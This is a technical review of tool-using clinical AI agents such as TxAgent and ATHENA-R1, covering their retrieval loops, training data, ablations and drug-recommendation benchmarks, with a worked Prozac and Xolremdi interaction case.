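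Developers can also train a model to search several times, refining its request each time. *ToolSearcher* (2026) compares methods on general-purpose libraries of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tools. It scores them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the needed tools and leaving out the others. When the library grew from 4,000 to 8,000 tools, the score for a single round of retrieval fell from 0.496 to 0.415. The score for Search-R1, which trains a model to search in several rounds, fell from 0.696 to 0.639. The ToolSearcher method, which also learns to search in several rounds, scored highest at every size, but its score also fell as the library grew.

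Each extra search or test call to a tool leaves its results in the model's input. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) describes this as a shortcoming of earlier methods, which let a model try out candidate tools but keep the failed attempts in its input while it works on the answer.

Zitnik's group has so far avoided most of these problems in its treatment system by not using the larger library. Gao and colleagues trained ATHENA-R1 with the same 212 tools that it uses to answer questions, so it never has to use an unfamiliar tool, but it also can't use the rest of the library.

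## The retrieval loop, worked through on one drug interaction

TxAgent searches for tools as part of a loop in which it also reasons, calls tools and reads the results. ATHENA-R1 works the same way.

### The loop, step by step

The pattern comes from ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result, and writes the next thought. They prompted a general-purpose model to do this with a few worked examples, whereas TxAgent was fine-tuned on 85,340 reasoning traces.

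The algorithm that Gao and colleagues publish for TxAgent comes down to six steps:

1. The model reads the question, the reasoning trace so far, and the descriptions of the tools it has on hand. At the start, the trace is empty.
2. It writes a thought about what the trace already answers and what is missing. If nothing is missing, the thought includes a marker that announces the final answer, and the model goes to step 6.
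3. If no tool on hand fits, the model calls ToolRAG, the search from the previous section, which adds new candidates to its list. It then returns to step 1.
4. If a tool does fit, the model writes one or several calls, and a program runs them.
5. The program adds the thought, the calls and the results to the trace, and the model returns to step 1.
6. The model writes its answer and calls a tool named Finish, which ends the loop.

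In the paper's notation, the thought and the calls at step i are

Tᵢ = F(Q, Rᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ)

Cᵢ = F(Q, Rᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ, Pᵢ)

where F is the language model, Q the question, Rᵢ₋₁ the trace up to the previous step, and Pᵢ the tools on hand. Tᵢ appears in the second line because the model reads its own thought before it writes a call. The model carries nothing from one step to the next except this text.

Nothing outside the model checks whether it was right to stop. The model can also get stuck repeating the same step. Gao and colleagues removed training examples that repeated an earlier thought or tool call, but Cofala and colleagues still saw TxAgent call the same tool repeatedly because it had formatted an argument name incorrectly.

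### Prozac and Xolremdi, call by call

One case in the TxAgent paper concerns a patient who takes Prozac (fluoxetine) for major depression and is considering adding Xolremdi (mavorixafor) for WHIM syndrome. WHIM is a rare inherited immune disorder in which white blood cells stay trapped in the bone marrow, causing warts, low antibody levels and repeated infections. Mavorixafor helps release those cells. The FDA approved it in 2024, too late for TxAgent's training data.

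The two drugs interact through CYP2D6, a liver enzyme that breaks down many medicines. A drug that the enzyme breaks down is its substrate, and a drug that blocks the enzyme is an inhibitor. If a patient takes both, the substrate can build up as if the patient had taken a larger dose. Mavorixafor is an inhibitor. The Xolremdi label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, reports that when healthy volunteers took mavorixafor with dextromethorphan, a cough medicine that CYP2D6 clears, their total exposure to dextromethorphan rose ninefold.

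TxAgent reaches its answer in four steps:

| Step | What is missing | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools for indications and contraindications | ToolRAG | A list of candidate tools |
| 2 | What Xolremdi treats, and what rules it out | *get_indications* and *get_contraindications* for Xolremdi, together | It treats WHIM syndrome; its label rules out use with drugs that depend on CYP2D6 for clearance |
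| 3 | Whether that restriction covers Prozac | *get_drug_interactions* for Prozac | Prozac is both a substrate and an inhibitor of CYP2D6 |
| 4 | Nothing | Finish | The patient should not take the two together |

The Xolremdi label describes a class of drugs without naming fluoxetine (Prozac), so the model has to find out whether Prozac belongs to that class. Xolremdi blocks CYP2D6, according to its label, and CYP2D6 breaks down Prozac, according to the Prozac label, so Xolremdi should raise the level of Prozac in the body. TxAgent had no particular reason to look for CYP2D6 in the Prozac label until it had read about the enzyme in the Xolremdi label.

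TxAgent's answer also includes the point that both drugs inhibit CYP2D6, so together they could raise the level of any third drug the enzyme clears. That would matter if the patient needed codeine or tramadol, for example, but Gao and colleagues mention no third drug.

### Which drug affects which

In their results section, Gao and colleagues describe Xolremdi as raising the level of Prozac. In their discussion section, they reverse the direction, saying the patient should avoid the combination because Prozac, a CYP2D6 inhibitor, "alters Xolremdi's metabolism". A prescriber needs to know which is right, because the direction determines which drug's dose to change and which drug's side effects to watch for.

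The labels support the results section. The FDA label for Xolremdi has one subsection on what other drugs do to Xolremdi and another on what Xolremdi does to other drugs, and the CYP2D6 restriction is in the second. The first halves the usual 400 mg dose of Xolremdi for patients on strong CYP3A4 inhibitors but includes no dose change for CYP2D6 inhibitors. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of Product Characteristics* divides the interactions the same way. The reversed version has some basis, since CYP2D6 breaks down some mavorixafor and the FDA's 2023 Prozac label lists fluoxetine as a potent inhibitor of the enzyme. But CYP3A4 is responsible for most of the breakdown, so Prozac probably has a modest effect on Xolremdi.

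The answer itself also has a problem. The Xolremdi label rules out drugs that are "highly dependent" on CYP2D6 for clearance, but Gao and colleagues leave out the word "highly" in their account. Prozac is a substrate of CYP2D6, but it may not be highly dependent on it. About 7% of people have reduced CYP2D6 activity, according to a 2009 Prozac label from the FDA, and they show roughly how the body handles Prozac when the enzyme is weak. An older version of the label, *Prozac PI* (2005), reports that the total amount of active drug in their blood was not significantly higher than in other people, because other pathways also clear it. Prozac also inhibits much of a patient's CYP2D6, which leaves less for Xolremdi to block.

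The link that TxAgent found is real, but "contraindicated" is probably too strong a word for it. The European document lists dextromethorphan, codeine and tramadol as examples of drugs whose clearance depends heavily on the enzyme, and does not name fluoxetine. Pharmacists could disagree, since at least one consumer drug guide lists fluoxetine as a drug to avoid with mavorixafor. TxAgent treats the label's condition as met because it found the word "substrate", and it doesn't look up how much of fluoxetine's clearance depends on the enzyme.

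Gao and colleagues' account leaves out another risk. Xolremdi lengthens the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and reset, and lengthening it can set off a dangerous heart rhythm. A 2013 FDA label for Prozac includes a warning about the same effect. The Xolremdi label calls for an electrocardiogram before and during treatment if a patient takes another drug known to prolong the interval. Xolremdi's effect also grows with the concentration of mavorixafor, so even a modest rise caused by Prozac could matter.

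TxAgent probably saw part of this warning in step 3, when it retrieved the drug interactions section of the Prozac label. The label refers readers to that section for the QT warning. TxAgent never retrieved the matching section for Xolremdi, and it stopped once it had one reason to advise against the combination. If the doctor then decided that the CYP2D6 objection was too weak and prescribed both drugs, nothing in TxAgent's answer, as Gao and colleagues describe it, would prompt the doctor to order an electrocardiogram.

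### Why a single search could miss the link

A conventional retrieval system would instead search using the patient's question, which mentions Prozac, depression, Xolremdi and WHIM syndrome. The question doesn't mention CYP2D6, because the person asking doesn't know that the enzyme matters.

The search would easily find passages on what each drug treats. It might also find the Xolremdi contraindication, although that is a single sentence about clearance that shares little with the question beyond the drug's name. The matching passage in the Prozac label is harder to find because it concerns CYP2D6 and does not mention Xolremdi or WHIM syndrome. It is also the seventh subsection under drug interactions in the 2023 label, so it competes with passages about other interactions, such as those with older antidepressants. If the search returned only the Xolremdi passage, the model would have to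 supply the Prozac information from memory.

If the patient took metformin instead of Prozac, one search for "mavorixafor" and "metformin" would probably find the whole answer in one sentence of the Xolremdi label. That sentence says mavorixafor may make metformin less effective and doctors should monitor blood sugar.

A system could solve the Prozac case without a loop. Because the question names both drugs, it could fetch both complete labels at the start and look for anything they have in common. This would also have turned up the QT warnings, but, as with the DailyMed tool, the system would have had a lot of text to read. A loop is harder to replace when the question doesn't name the second drug, as in the search for a substitute for the 77-year-old man's hydrochlorothiazide.

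### Removing the reasoning, then the steps

The Prozac case shows how the loop works but not how much it contributes. Gao and colleagues measured that with ablations, which remove one part of a system and test the rest. The scores below match the paper's multiple-choice results.

| Version of TxAgent | DrugPC | TreatmentPC |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.8% | 86.8% |
| No written reasoning between calls | 71.5% | 64.9% |
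| Training examples of one step only | 71.6% | 66.9% |
| One step allowed when answering | not reported | 73.5% |

The first ablation trained a separate version of the model on data with the thoughts removed, so it wrote its tool calls directly. Accuracy fell by 22.3 points on DrugPC and 21.5 points on TreatmentPC. The paper gives the starting score on TreatmentPC as 86.4% in this ablation and 86.8% elsewhere. Although this version could still call tools repeatedly, it scored lower on TreatmentPC than the full model did when it had to answer at once.

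The Prozac case suggests why. After step 2, the thought turns a line about CYP2D6 into a question about Prozac, and the next call follows from that question. Without a thought, the model has to get from the label text to the right call in one go, and later has to combine the two labels without writing down how they connect. (A thought can improve the answer without being the real reason for it, a problem that a later section takes up.)

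The ablation can't show how much of the loss comes from the model lacking thoughts when it answers. Deleting the thoughts from the training data also removed explanations of how to interpret results, so the second model may have learned less. Gao and colleagues could have tested the original model with its thoughts switched off, but it might do badly just because it had always written thoughts before.

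Changing the step limit is a cleaner test, because the model and its training stay the same. When TxAgent reaches the limit, the program inserts the marker for a final answer, and the model must answer from what it has gathered. With a limit of one step, TxAgent answers without any lookups and scores 73.5% on TreatmentPC. Without a limit, it scores 13.3 points higher, or about 61 more correct answers out of 456, which is far too large a gap to be chance.

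Without looking anything up, TxAgent scored 73.5%, compared with 56.1% for its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same questions. So fine-tuning accounts for about 17 points of TxAgent's advantage, and the loop adds 13. Some of those 17 points may come from remembered facts. The benchmark starts from drugs approved in 2024, which the training data exclude, but it compares them with other treatments for the same disease, many of which are older drugs whose labels TxAgent could have seen in training. The answer options also help, because a model can rule out three familiar drugs and pick the one that remains. The loop may therefore matter more when there are no options. On TreatmentPC questions without options, TxAgent took significantly more steps and made more calls.

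Accuracy rose as the step limit increased to about five, then levelled off. The plateau reflects how many steps the questions need as much as how the model works. TxAgent's training data contain 177,626 steps in 85,340 traces, an average of about two steps and just over three calls per question. The Prozac case took four steps. If few questions need more than five, a higher limit makes little difference, because the model has already finished most of them. A question about a hospital patient on ten medicines could need many more steps, and the benchmark doesn't show whether TxAgent would stay accurate over a trace that long.

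Gao and colleagues also limited the number of steps in the training examples, but not the number the model could take when answering. Trained only on one-step examples, it did about as badly as the version without thoughts. It lost 22.2 points on DrugPC and 19.9 on TreatmentPC, yet they write that the drop was larger on TreatmentPC and conclude that complex treatment decisions need stronger multi-step reasoning. Training on longer traces clearly helped on both, but there is no sign in this experiment that it helped more on the harder questions.

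Cofala and colleagues tested finding the evidence separately from answering with it. They gave other models each question and the text that TxAgent had retrieved for it in one run, in a single prompt with no loop. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models answered more accurately than TxAgent with this text, but less accurately without it. On these questions, TxAgent's loop had found much of the evidence needed, and a stronger model made better use of it. Developers could therefore use a small model to run the searches and a larger one to write the answer.

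## Whether evidence-seeking has to be trained

TxAgent and ATHENA-R1 learned to look up evidence by training on tens of thousands of examples. Zitnik's group argues that this training was necessary because a model that has the tools but not the training will not gather the right evidence. If the group is wrong, developers could give the same tools to a strong general-purpose model, skip the training, and switch to a better model whenever one comes out.

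### Where the training examples come from

Gao and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to produce 85,340 questions with a reasoning trace for each, because writing the examples by hand would have cost too much. The first stage of ATHENA-R1's training uses a dataset with the same number of questions and traces.

For some questions, a program picks a drug at random and takes one section of its label, and GPT-4o writes a question that the section answers. For others, the program collects the labels of the drugs for one disease and GPT-4o compares them, so the question can depend on a small difference, such as which drug suits a pregnant patient. Others start from a chain of tools in which each tool's output feeds the next, such as one that finds a disease's code and another that uses the code to search for protein targets. GPT-4o then checks every question, and the program discards those that add facts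 missing from the source, can't be answered from it, or have an explanation that makes no sense.

Two copies of GPT-4o write each trace. The Solver reasons and calls the real tools, while the Helper, which has the correct answer, gives the Solver a hint before each step. If the Solver reaches a wrong answer, the Helper sends it back to work and the wrong step is removed from the trace. The program uses the source material behind the question to choose suitable tools, which the Solver has from the start. The Solver still writes a request for each tool as though it had to find it.

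The finished trace reads as if its writer didn't know the answer, although hints steered every step. This probably makes the examples too tidy. A model that learns from them sees hardly any cases of reaching a wrong conclusion and then correcting it, as doctors often do with puzzling patients.

Gao and colleagues removed traces in which GPT-4o answered from general knowledge instead of a tool's result. Of their filters, this one matters most for evidence-seeking, because the answers in the remaining examples depend on a lookup.

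For fine-tuning, they cut each trace into steps. A four-step trace, like the one for Prozac and Xolremdi, becomes four training examples. In each, the model sees the question and the steps so far and has to write the next thought and tool calls. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token xₜ. A token to which it gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.1 adds 2.3. The sum covers only the text that the model has to write, not the text that the tools returned, so that the model learns to request records and not to predict them. The computing cost was small, at about ten days' work for one high-end graphics processor.

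The content of the training examples also matters. When Gao and colleagues trained TxAgent only on one-step traces, it lost about 20 points on TreatmentPC and 22 on DrugPC, apparently because it had learned to stop early. But dropping the longer traces also shrank the training set, so having fewer examples may explain part of the loss.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

In its second training stage, ATHENA-R1 learns from its own attempts rather than GPT-4o's. The model tries each question several times, and the training procedure scores the reasoning in each attempt, including whether the model gathers evidence, bases its tool use on that evidence, and proceeds logically without repeating itself.

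The update is group-relative, meaning that each attempt competes only with other attempts at the same question. The newsletter post Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* gives the calculation:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The download page for the model, mims-harvard's *ATHENA R1 Qwen3 8B*, has a sample question about adjusting the dose of metformin at an eGFR of 35. The label's contraindications section would allow the drug at that level, but its dosage section advises against starting it. Suppose the model makes four attempts, with these invented rewards:

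| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both sections, then answers | 0.95 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
| Reads both, but makes one call twice | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| Reads only the contraindications | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| Answers from memory | 0.25 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

The mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is √((0.35² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.35²) / 4) = 0.25. Training makes the thoughts and calls in the top attempt much more likely and those in the bottom one much less likely, and barely changes the likelihood of those in the middle two. The attempt from memory becomes less likely here even if its answer was right.

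Because attempts are compared with each other, the model isn't penalized when a question is hard. Training still reinforces the best of four poor attempts, but the model learns nothing from four equally good ones.

On open-ended TreatmentPC questions, which give the model no answer options, Zitnik's group reports 39.2% for the untrained Qwen3-8B, 66.5% after fine-tuning and 74.8% after 60 steps of reinforcement learning. The first gain is hard to interpret because the group lists Qwen3 among the models that answered without tools. The 27 points therefore seem to combine the effect of training with the effect of having tools, and these have to be separated to settle whether evidence-seeking must be trained.

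The gain of 8.3 points from reinforcement learning, or about 38 of the 456 questions, is easier to attribute to training, because the model had the tools both before and after. But the trained model's 74.8% is no better than the 75.0% that Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 for TxAgent, which scored that on the same open-ended questions without reinforcement learning. In both tests, the model answered freely and then matched its answer to one of the options. The comparison is rough because the two systems have different base models, but reinforcement learning may mostly have made up for a weaker starting point.

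### The argument that access is not enough

The group's main figure for ATHENA-R1 on TreatmentPC is higher, at 82.9%, against 72.2% for GPT-5 without tools. Its argument for training runs as follows:

1. To answer a treatment question, a model has to know what evidence to look for before it reaches a conclusion.
2. A strong model doesn't look just because it can. With optional tools, GPT-5 used them on 1% of questions and scored 66.9%.
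3. Forcing it to look doesn't help. When GPT-5 had to call a tool on every question, it scored 70.2%, still below its score without tools.
4. A far smaller model with the same tools, trained to use them, called them on every question and scored 82.9%.
5. So the ability comes from training, not from the tools or from the size of the model.

GPT-5 used the tools on only about five of the 456 questions (1%), which matters to anyone who wants answers they can check against a record. This tool use can't explain most of its 5.3-point drop to 66.9%, because even if the tools had spoiled all five answers, the score would have fallen by only about one point. The rest must have another cause, perhaps the wording of the prompt, the added tool descriptions or chance variation in a single run.

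Cofala and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested other models on TxAgent's evidence. TxAgent's prompt has a special structure that guides it through the loop, but the researchers removed this structure because it made the other models perform worse. A prompt that suits a model trained on it can worsen the performance of one that wasn't, and this may have happened to GPT-5.

The forced condition shows little either way. The gap between 70.2% and 72.2% is nine questions, which chance could easily produce. A model forced to call a tool can also ignore the result and answer from memory. The test therefore found no benefit from tools for GPT-5, but it is far from showing that GPT-5 couldn't benefit.

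After ATHENA-R1 writes a free-form answer, a second step matches it to one of the original options. mims-harvard provides two ways to do this, and the score depends on which is used. It is 82.9% when GPT-5 does the matching and 74.8% when ATHENA-R1 does it. The 8.1-point difference is almost as large as the gain from reinforcement learning.

| Who matches the answers | ATHENA-R1 | GPT-5, no tools | Lead |
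|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for both | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| Each model for itself | 74.8% | 72.2% | 2.6 points |

A lead of 2.6 points is 12 questions. There are reasons to let either model match the written answers to the options. A small model may write a correct answer and then pick the wrong letter, so its own matching would understate how often it answers correctly. But if ATHENA-R1's answer fits none of the options well, GPT-5 may choose the one it would have picked itself, and part of the credit would then belong to GPT-5. Having clinicians match a sample of the answers would show which happens more often.

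The other baselines may not have had GPT-5's help. The scores for DeepSeek-R1 (67.5%) and ToolACE (13.4%) are the same as in the TxAgent paper, where each model matched its own answers, so the group probably reused them.

The source of the questions also favours the trained model. Gao and colleagues built TreatmentPC from the FDA labels that the tools return, using the same GPT-4o system that wrote the training questions. ATHENA-R1 has learned to consult the labels that the answer key is based on. GPT-5 draws on all its training data, including guidelines and textbooks, and could give a medically defensible answer that would be scored as wrong.

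The group's case is much stronger for small models. ToolACE and WattTool, 8-billion-parameter models with general training in tool calls, scored 13.4% and 5.9% on these questions with the full tool library. Llama-3.1-8B, their base model, scored 33.1% without tools.

### Untrained models with a search engine

Xie and Zhang, whose CureAgent took second place in the tool-use track of CURE-Bench, ran Google's Gemini models on the competition's second test set with and without Google search. Nobody had trained these models on ToolUniverse or on this type of question.

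| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 71.0% | 81.3% |

With search, even the smallest Gemini model matched TxAgent's score of 69.3%, and the newest beat it by 12 points. Gains of six to ten points on a set of 2,491 questions are far too large to be due to chance. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must train on treatment questions before it can benefit from evidence.

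Zitnik's group saw similar gains itself when it gave ToolUniverse to two general-purpose coding agents that it had not trained on the tools.

Google presumably trains its Gemini models to use Google search, as OpenAI trains its models to call tools, so "untrained" here means only that a model had no training specific to treatment. The CureAgent result shows that a model can do without that training, but it doesn't show that models learn to search just by being larger.

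It is less clear why search helped Gemini when tools didn't help GPT-5. Google search returns ordinary web pages, including guidelines and drug reference sites, while most of ATHENA-R1's tools return sections of labels. Gemini also used its own developer's search function rather than another group's tools. The questions differed too, since 31% of those in the second test set, by Cofala and colleagues' count, show the answer options from the start, which lets a model search for each option by name. The GPT-5 test on TreatmentPC had no such questions.

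Xie and Zhang also tested open models, but their conclusion about them goes beyond the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.7%, Qwen3-8B 36.3% and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B 39.9%. They infer that open models can't carry out the retrieval process without fine-tuning on the tools. But their published code lists every open model except TxAgent as answering from internal knowledge, so the scores show only how well these models answer without tools.

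Open models do much better when they are given evidence. GPT-OSS beat TxAgent when Cofala and colleagues gave it the text that TxAgent had retrieved, and even Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B, which are half TxAgent's size, reached high accuracy. The experiment also offers some support for training, because TxAgent's fine-tuned Llama used the text better than the original Llama did, so fine-tuning had improved its use of evidence as well as its retrieval.

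### A trained searcher and an untrained judge

CureAgent itself combines the two approaches. Xie and Zhang had noticed that TxAgent often found the right evidence and then answered against it, so they left the searching to TxAgent and gave the final judgement to a larger model. In the winning version, a question goes through these steps:

1. Ten copies of TxAgent work on it separately, each calling the original 211 tools.
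2. A program keeps the tool calls that the copies made most often, along with a reasoning trace for their most common answer.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads this material, searches Google if it needs more, and answers.
4. Two other groups of ten copies, each with its own Gemini, do the same, and the three answers go to a majority vote.

A last program puts the answer into the format that the competition requires. Xie and Zhang trained nothing themselves. Their scores on the second test set show what each part adds:

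| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 63.1% |
| TxAgent alone | 69.3% |
| 30 copies of TxAgent, voting | 73.5% |
| One TxAgent, one Gemini | 74.7% |
| Ten TxAgents, one Gemini | 78.5% |
| 30 TxAgents in one pool, three Geminis | 80.5% |
| Three groups of ten, one Gemini each | 81.4% |
| The same, with Google search | 83.8% |

The best evidence for training the searcher is in the fourth row. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 11.6 points from a single run of TxAgent, which was trained to search, compared with 6.5 from Google search. However, Gemini received TxAgent's reasoning as well as the facts it found, and the reasoning may account for some of the difference.

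Xie and Zhang argue that the separate groups matter because one large pool discards rare but important evidence before it reaches the judge. This is plausible, but using separate groups added 0.9 points, or about 21 questions, and a second run might not repeat that gain. Going from one TxAgent to ten added 3.8 points.

Gemini 3 Pro preview, working alone with a search engine, came within 2.5 points of this system of 30 searchers and three judges. Google released it after the competition, and Xie and Zhang did not try it as the judge. They suggest that as general models improve, a prompted model might replace the fine-tuned searcher. They did not test this by letting Gemini call the ToolUniverse tools itself, so it is unclear whether TxAgent's contribution came from its training or from the tools it could use.

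### Putting the loop in the program

Developers can also make a model look for evidence by building the search into the surrounding software. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs on GPT-5-mini with no extra training. It has 57 "skills", similar to tools, for sources such as openFDA, ChEMBL and PubMed. In its fuller mode, the model plans a query, retrieves records, drafts an answer and scores how sufficient the evidence is on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.7, the program starts another round, up to a limit of two, and then falls back on a web search. The lookup is a fixed step in the program, so the model can't skip it as GPT-5 did.

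Wang and colleagues compared DrugClaw with ToolUniverse and two other agents, all running on GPT-5-mini, and with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 answering directly. DrugClaw came first on every main measure over 3,772 drug questions, including answer correctness. It had an advantage similar to ATHENA-R1's, because the researchers made the answer key by querying the databases through the same skills that DrugClaw uses. DrugClaw also came first, with 92.0%, on 751 drug-related questions from a US medical licensing exam set. This is better evidence that the method works, because the researchers did not write those questions.

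Without some such structure, models with access to databases can still invent evidence. *DeepRoot* (2026) tested models on remedies in historical medical texts. A second model, acting as judge, flagged invented evidence in 87% of its assessments of a model that could call ChEMBL, Open Targets and PubMed directly. The rate was 7% to 10% when models worked from a knowledge graph, a structured network of facts that software had assembled from the sources beforehand. The sample was only 30 claims, but the gap is large. It supports the view of Zitnik's group that access is not enough, though here the improvement came from organising the evidence better rather than from training.

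### Models from late 2026

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are both out of date, and newer general-purpose models are better at using tools. *KlinikeBench* (2026) scores 31 models on 333 clinical tasks, with separate marks for diagnosis and for tool use:

| Model | Diagnosis | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.9% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% |
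| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% |

The tool-use score of OpenAI's models tripled from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's rose by 22 points from Claude Opus 4.8 to 5.5, while its diagnosis score hardly changed. These are general-purpose models, so skill with clinical tools can evidently improve without a training set like TxAgent's. They are still much worse at tool use than at diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5 gets nine in ten diagnoses right but earns only half the marks for tool use.

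The skill also seems to depend on the setting. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests models as agents in an electronic health record system. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 31.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.0%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor had gained more from web search on CURE-Bench than any other Gemini model. *TeleMedBench* (2026) tests models in online consultations, where GPT-6 Astra passed 24.3% of cases at its second-highest effort setting. Talking to a patient is a different task from looking up a drug, but a treatment agent in a clinic would need to do both.

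None of these scores measures how much a current model gains from drug databases. Someone could test this by running GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on TreatmentPC with no tools, with ATHENA-R1's 212 tools and with web search, using a prompt that suits the model and having clinicians match the answers. On the evidence so far, the large model would probably gain from the tools without special training if something made it use them. Small models do need the training, and some hospitals will want a small model. Gao and colleagues point out that an open model like TxAgent can run on a hospital's own computers, so patient records can stay there.

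## Drug recommendation: tests built from drug labels

A recommended drug must treat the patient's disease and not be ruled out by anything else about the patient, such as age, pregnancy, kidney function or another medicine. Labels help mostly with ruling drugs out, and they seldom narrow the list to one. In one example from the TxAgent paper, Gao and colleagues asked for a blood-pressure drug for a patient with AV block. TxAgent retrieved ten drugs, found two whose labels rule them out in AV block, and offered the other eight, which a doctor would still have to choose among.

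Each benchmark question needs one right answer, so the developers have to narrow eight possible answers to one. How Zitnik's group did this affects what the benchmark's scores mean.

### From a label to a question

The group tests its systems mainly on two sets of questions, DrugPC (for Drug Prescribing Card) and TreatmentPC. GPT-4o wrote both sets using the same program that produced the training questions.

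Gao and colleagues built DrugPC from the labels of drugs that the FDA approved in 2024, sorting the label sections into 11 tasks. Given the text of a section, GPT-4o wrote questions that could be answered from it, usually with four options each. Human reviewers refined the questions and removed those with no biomedical content, such as questions about manufacturers.

| DrugPC task | Questions |
|---|---|
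| Pharmacology | 565 |
| Warnings and safety | 515 |
| Dosage and administration, including indications | 507 |
| Information for patients | 349 |
| Use in specific populations | 333 |
| Drug overview | 242 |
| Storage and supply | 203 |
| Nonclinical toxicology | 172 |
| Clinical studies | 146 |
| Ingredients | 83 |
| Dependence and abuse | 53 |
| Total | 3,168 |

The ATHENA-R1 paper calls all 3,168 questions "treatment cases", though some are about matters such as how to store a vial. The three tasks closest to prescribing (warnings, dosage and specific populations) make up 43% of the set. Even in these tasks, the question usually names the drug, so the model has to look up a fact about it rather than decide whether to use it.

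TreatmentPC, with 456 questions, is the test that actually measures drug recommendation. To write each question, GPT-4o compares the labels of all the drugs for one disease, as it did for some of the training questions, but here the disease must be one that a 2024 drug treats. It then invents a patient, with instructions to include whatever features will "make one drug the definitive correct answer". For example, if only one of the drugs is suitable in pregnancy, the patient can be pregnant.

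GPT-4o narrows eight drugs to one by starting from a difference between their labels and writing a patient case around it. A doctor choosing for a real patient may find no such difference. TreatmentPC therefore consists of cases that labels can settle, at least as GPT-4o reads them.

Using 2024 drugs was meant to stop models from answering from memory. This worked for TxAgent, whose base model has older training data, but it works less well for newer models. GPT-5's training data run to September 2024, so they may cover many of these drugs. That would have helped GPT-5 in the comparison with ATHENA-R1, but ATHENA-R1 still did better.

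### Open book against closed book

The scores below are for open-ended questions.

| Model | DrugPC | TreatmentPC |
|---|---|---|
| ATHENA-R1 | 94.7% | 82.9% |
| TxAgent | 92.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 39.2% |

ATHENA-R1 scored 94.7% on DrugPC and GPT-5 scored 76.9%. The gap of 17.8 points, or more than 560 questions, is too large to be luck. But GPT-5 answered from memory, while ATHENA-R1 could open the label section from which GPT-4o had written the question. GPT-5's score is arguably the more surprising result. ATHENA-R1's score shows that it can reliably find the right section of a label and read it correctly.

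ATHENA-R1 leads by 10.7 points on TreatmentPC, scoring 82.9%. The test has only 456 questions, so that score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, and Gao and colleagues measured it in a single run.

TxAgent scored 1.7 points lower on DrugPC without the answer options than with them, and 11.8 points lower on TreatmentPC. A DrugPC question, such as one about a maximum dose, has the same answer with or without options, but the answer to a TreatmentPC question may depend on which options are listed.

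### The woman who had a heart attack

A sample question in the TxAgent paper shows the problem. A 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure has had a heart attack, takes a beta-blocker, and has normal kidney and liver function. Which drug would best reduce her cardiovascular risk further? The options are sitagliptin (for diabetes), Altace (the ACE inhibitor ramipril), Katerzia (the calcium-channel blocker amlodipine) and aspirin. Gao and colleagues give Altace as the answer, with a written explanation that ramipril is indicated for high-risk patients aged 55 and over.

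Altace is a good choice, but so is aspirin. US cardiology guidelines recommend both for someone like her, and since the question doesn't say she takes aspirin, many cardiologists would start with it. A system that reads labels would find little support for aspirin, because most US aspirin labels are for over-the-counter packs. These list minor aches and pains and refer people to a doctor for other uses.

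Without the options, the question is harder to mark. A statin would be an excellent answer, but it isn't one of the four options, and the matching step still has to match it to one of them.

TxAgent matched its own answers to the options, whereas a separate copy of GPT-5 did the matching for ATHENA-R1's main results. On TreatmentPC, the choice of matching method changes the score by 37 questions, the difference between 82.9% and 74.8%. Gao and colleagues state that the two methods use the same answer key and differ only in this step.

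The heart-attack question shows how the choice of matcher could affect the score so much. If ATHENA-R1 recommends ramipril, a small model may not recognise that Altace is the same drug, whereas GPT-5 can match them and give ATHENA-R1 credit for its correct answer. If ATHENA-R1 recommends a statin, GPT-5 has to choose among four drugs that the answer doesn't mention, so any mark gained comes from GPT-5's choice rather than ATHENA-R1's recommendation.

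The change of matcher also makes it harder to compare the group's own systems. ATHENA-R1 beat TxAgent by 2.6 points on DrugPC, but with GPT-5 as the matcher, so some or all of that gain may not come from better retrieval.

### Brand names, generic names and no names

A model should give the same answer whether a doctor writes Prozac or fluoxetine. To test this, Gao and colleagues made versions of DrugPC with only brand names (BrandPC) and only generic names (GenericPC). With the answer options visible, TxAgent scored 93.8% on the original, 93.6% on BrandPC and 93.7% on GenericPC. Most of this stability comes from the tools, because the openFDA rule searches both the brand-name and generic-name fields.

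GPT-4o scored 76.4% on the original questions and 77.3% when they used generic names. Its score with brand names was about 70%, as implied by the variance of 9.96 that the paper gives for the three scores. Using brand names instead of generic names therefore lowered its score by around seven points, presumably because less of its training text used the brand names of new drugs.

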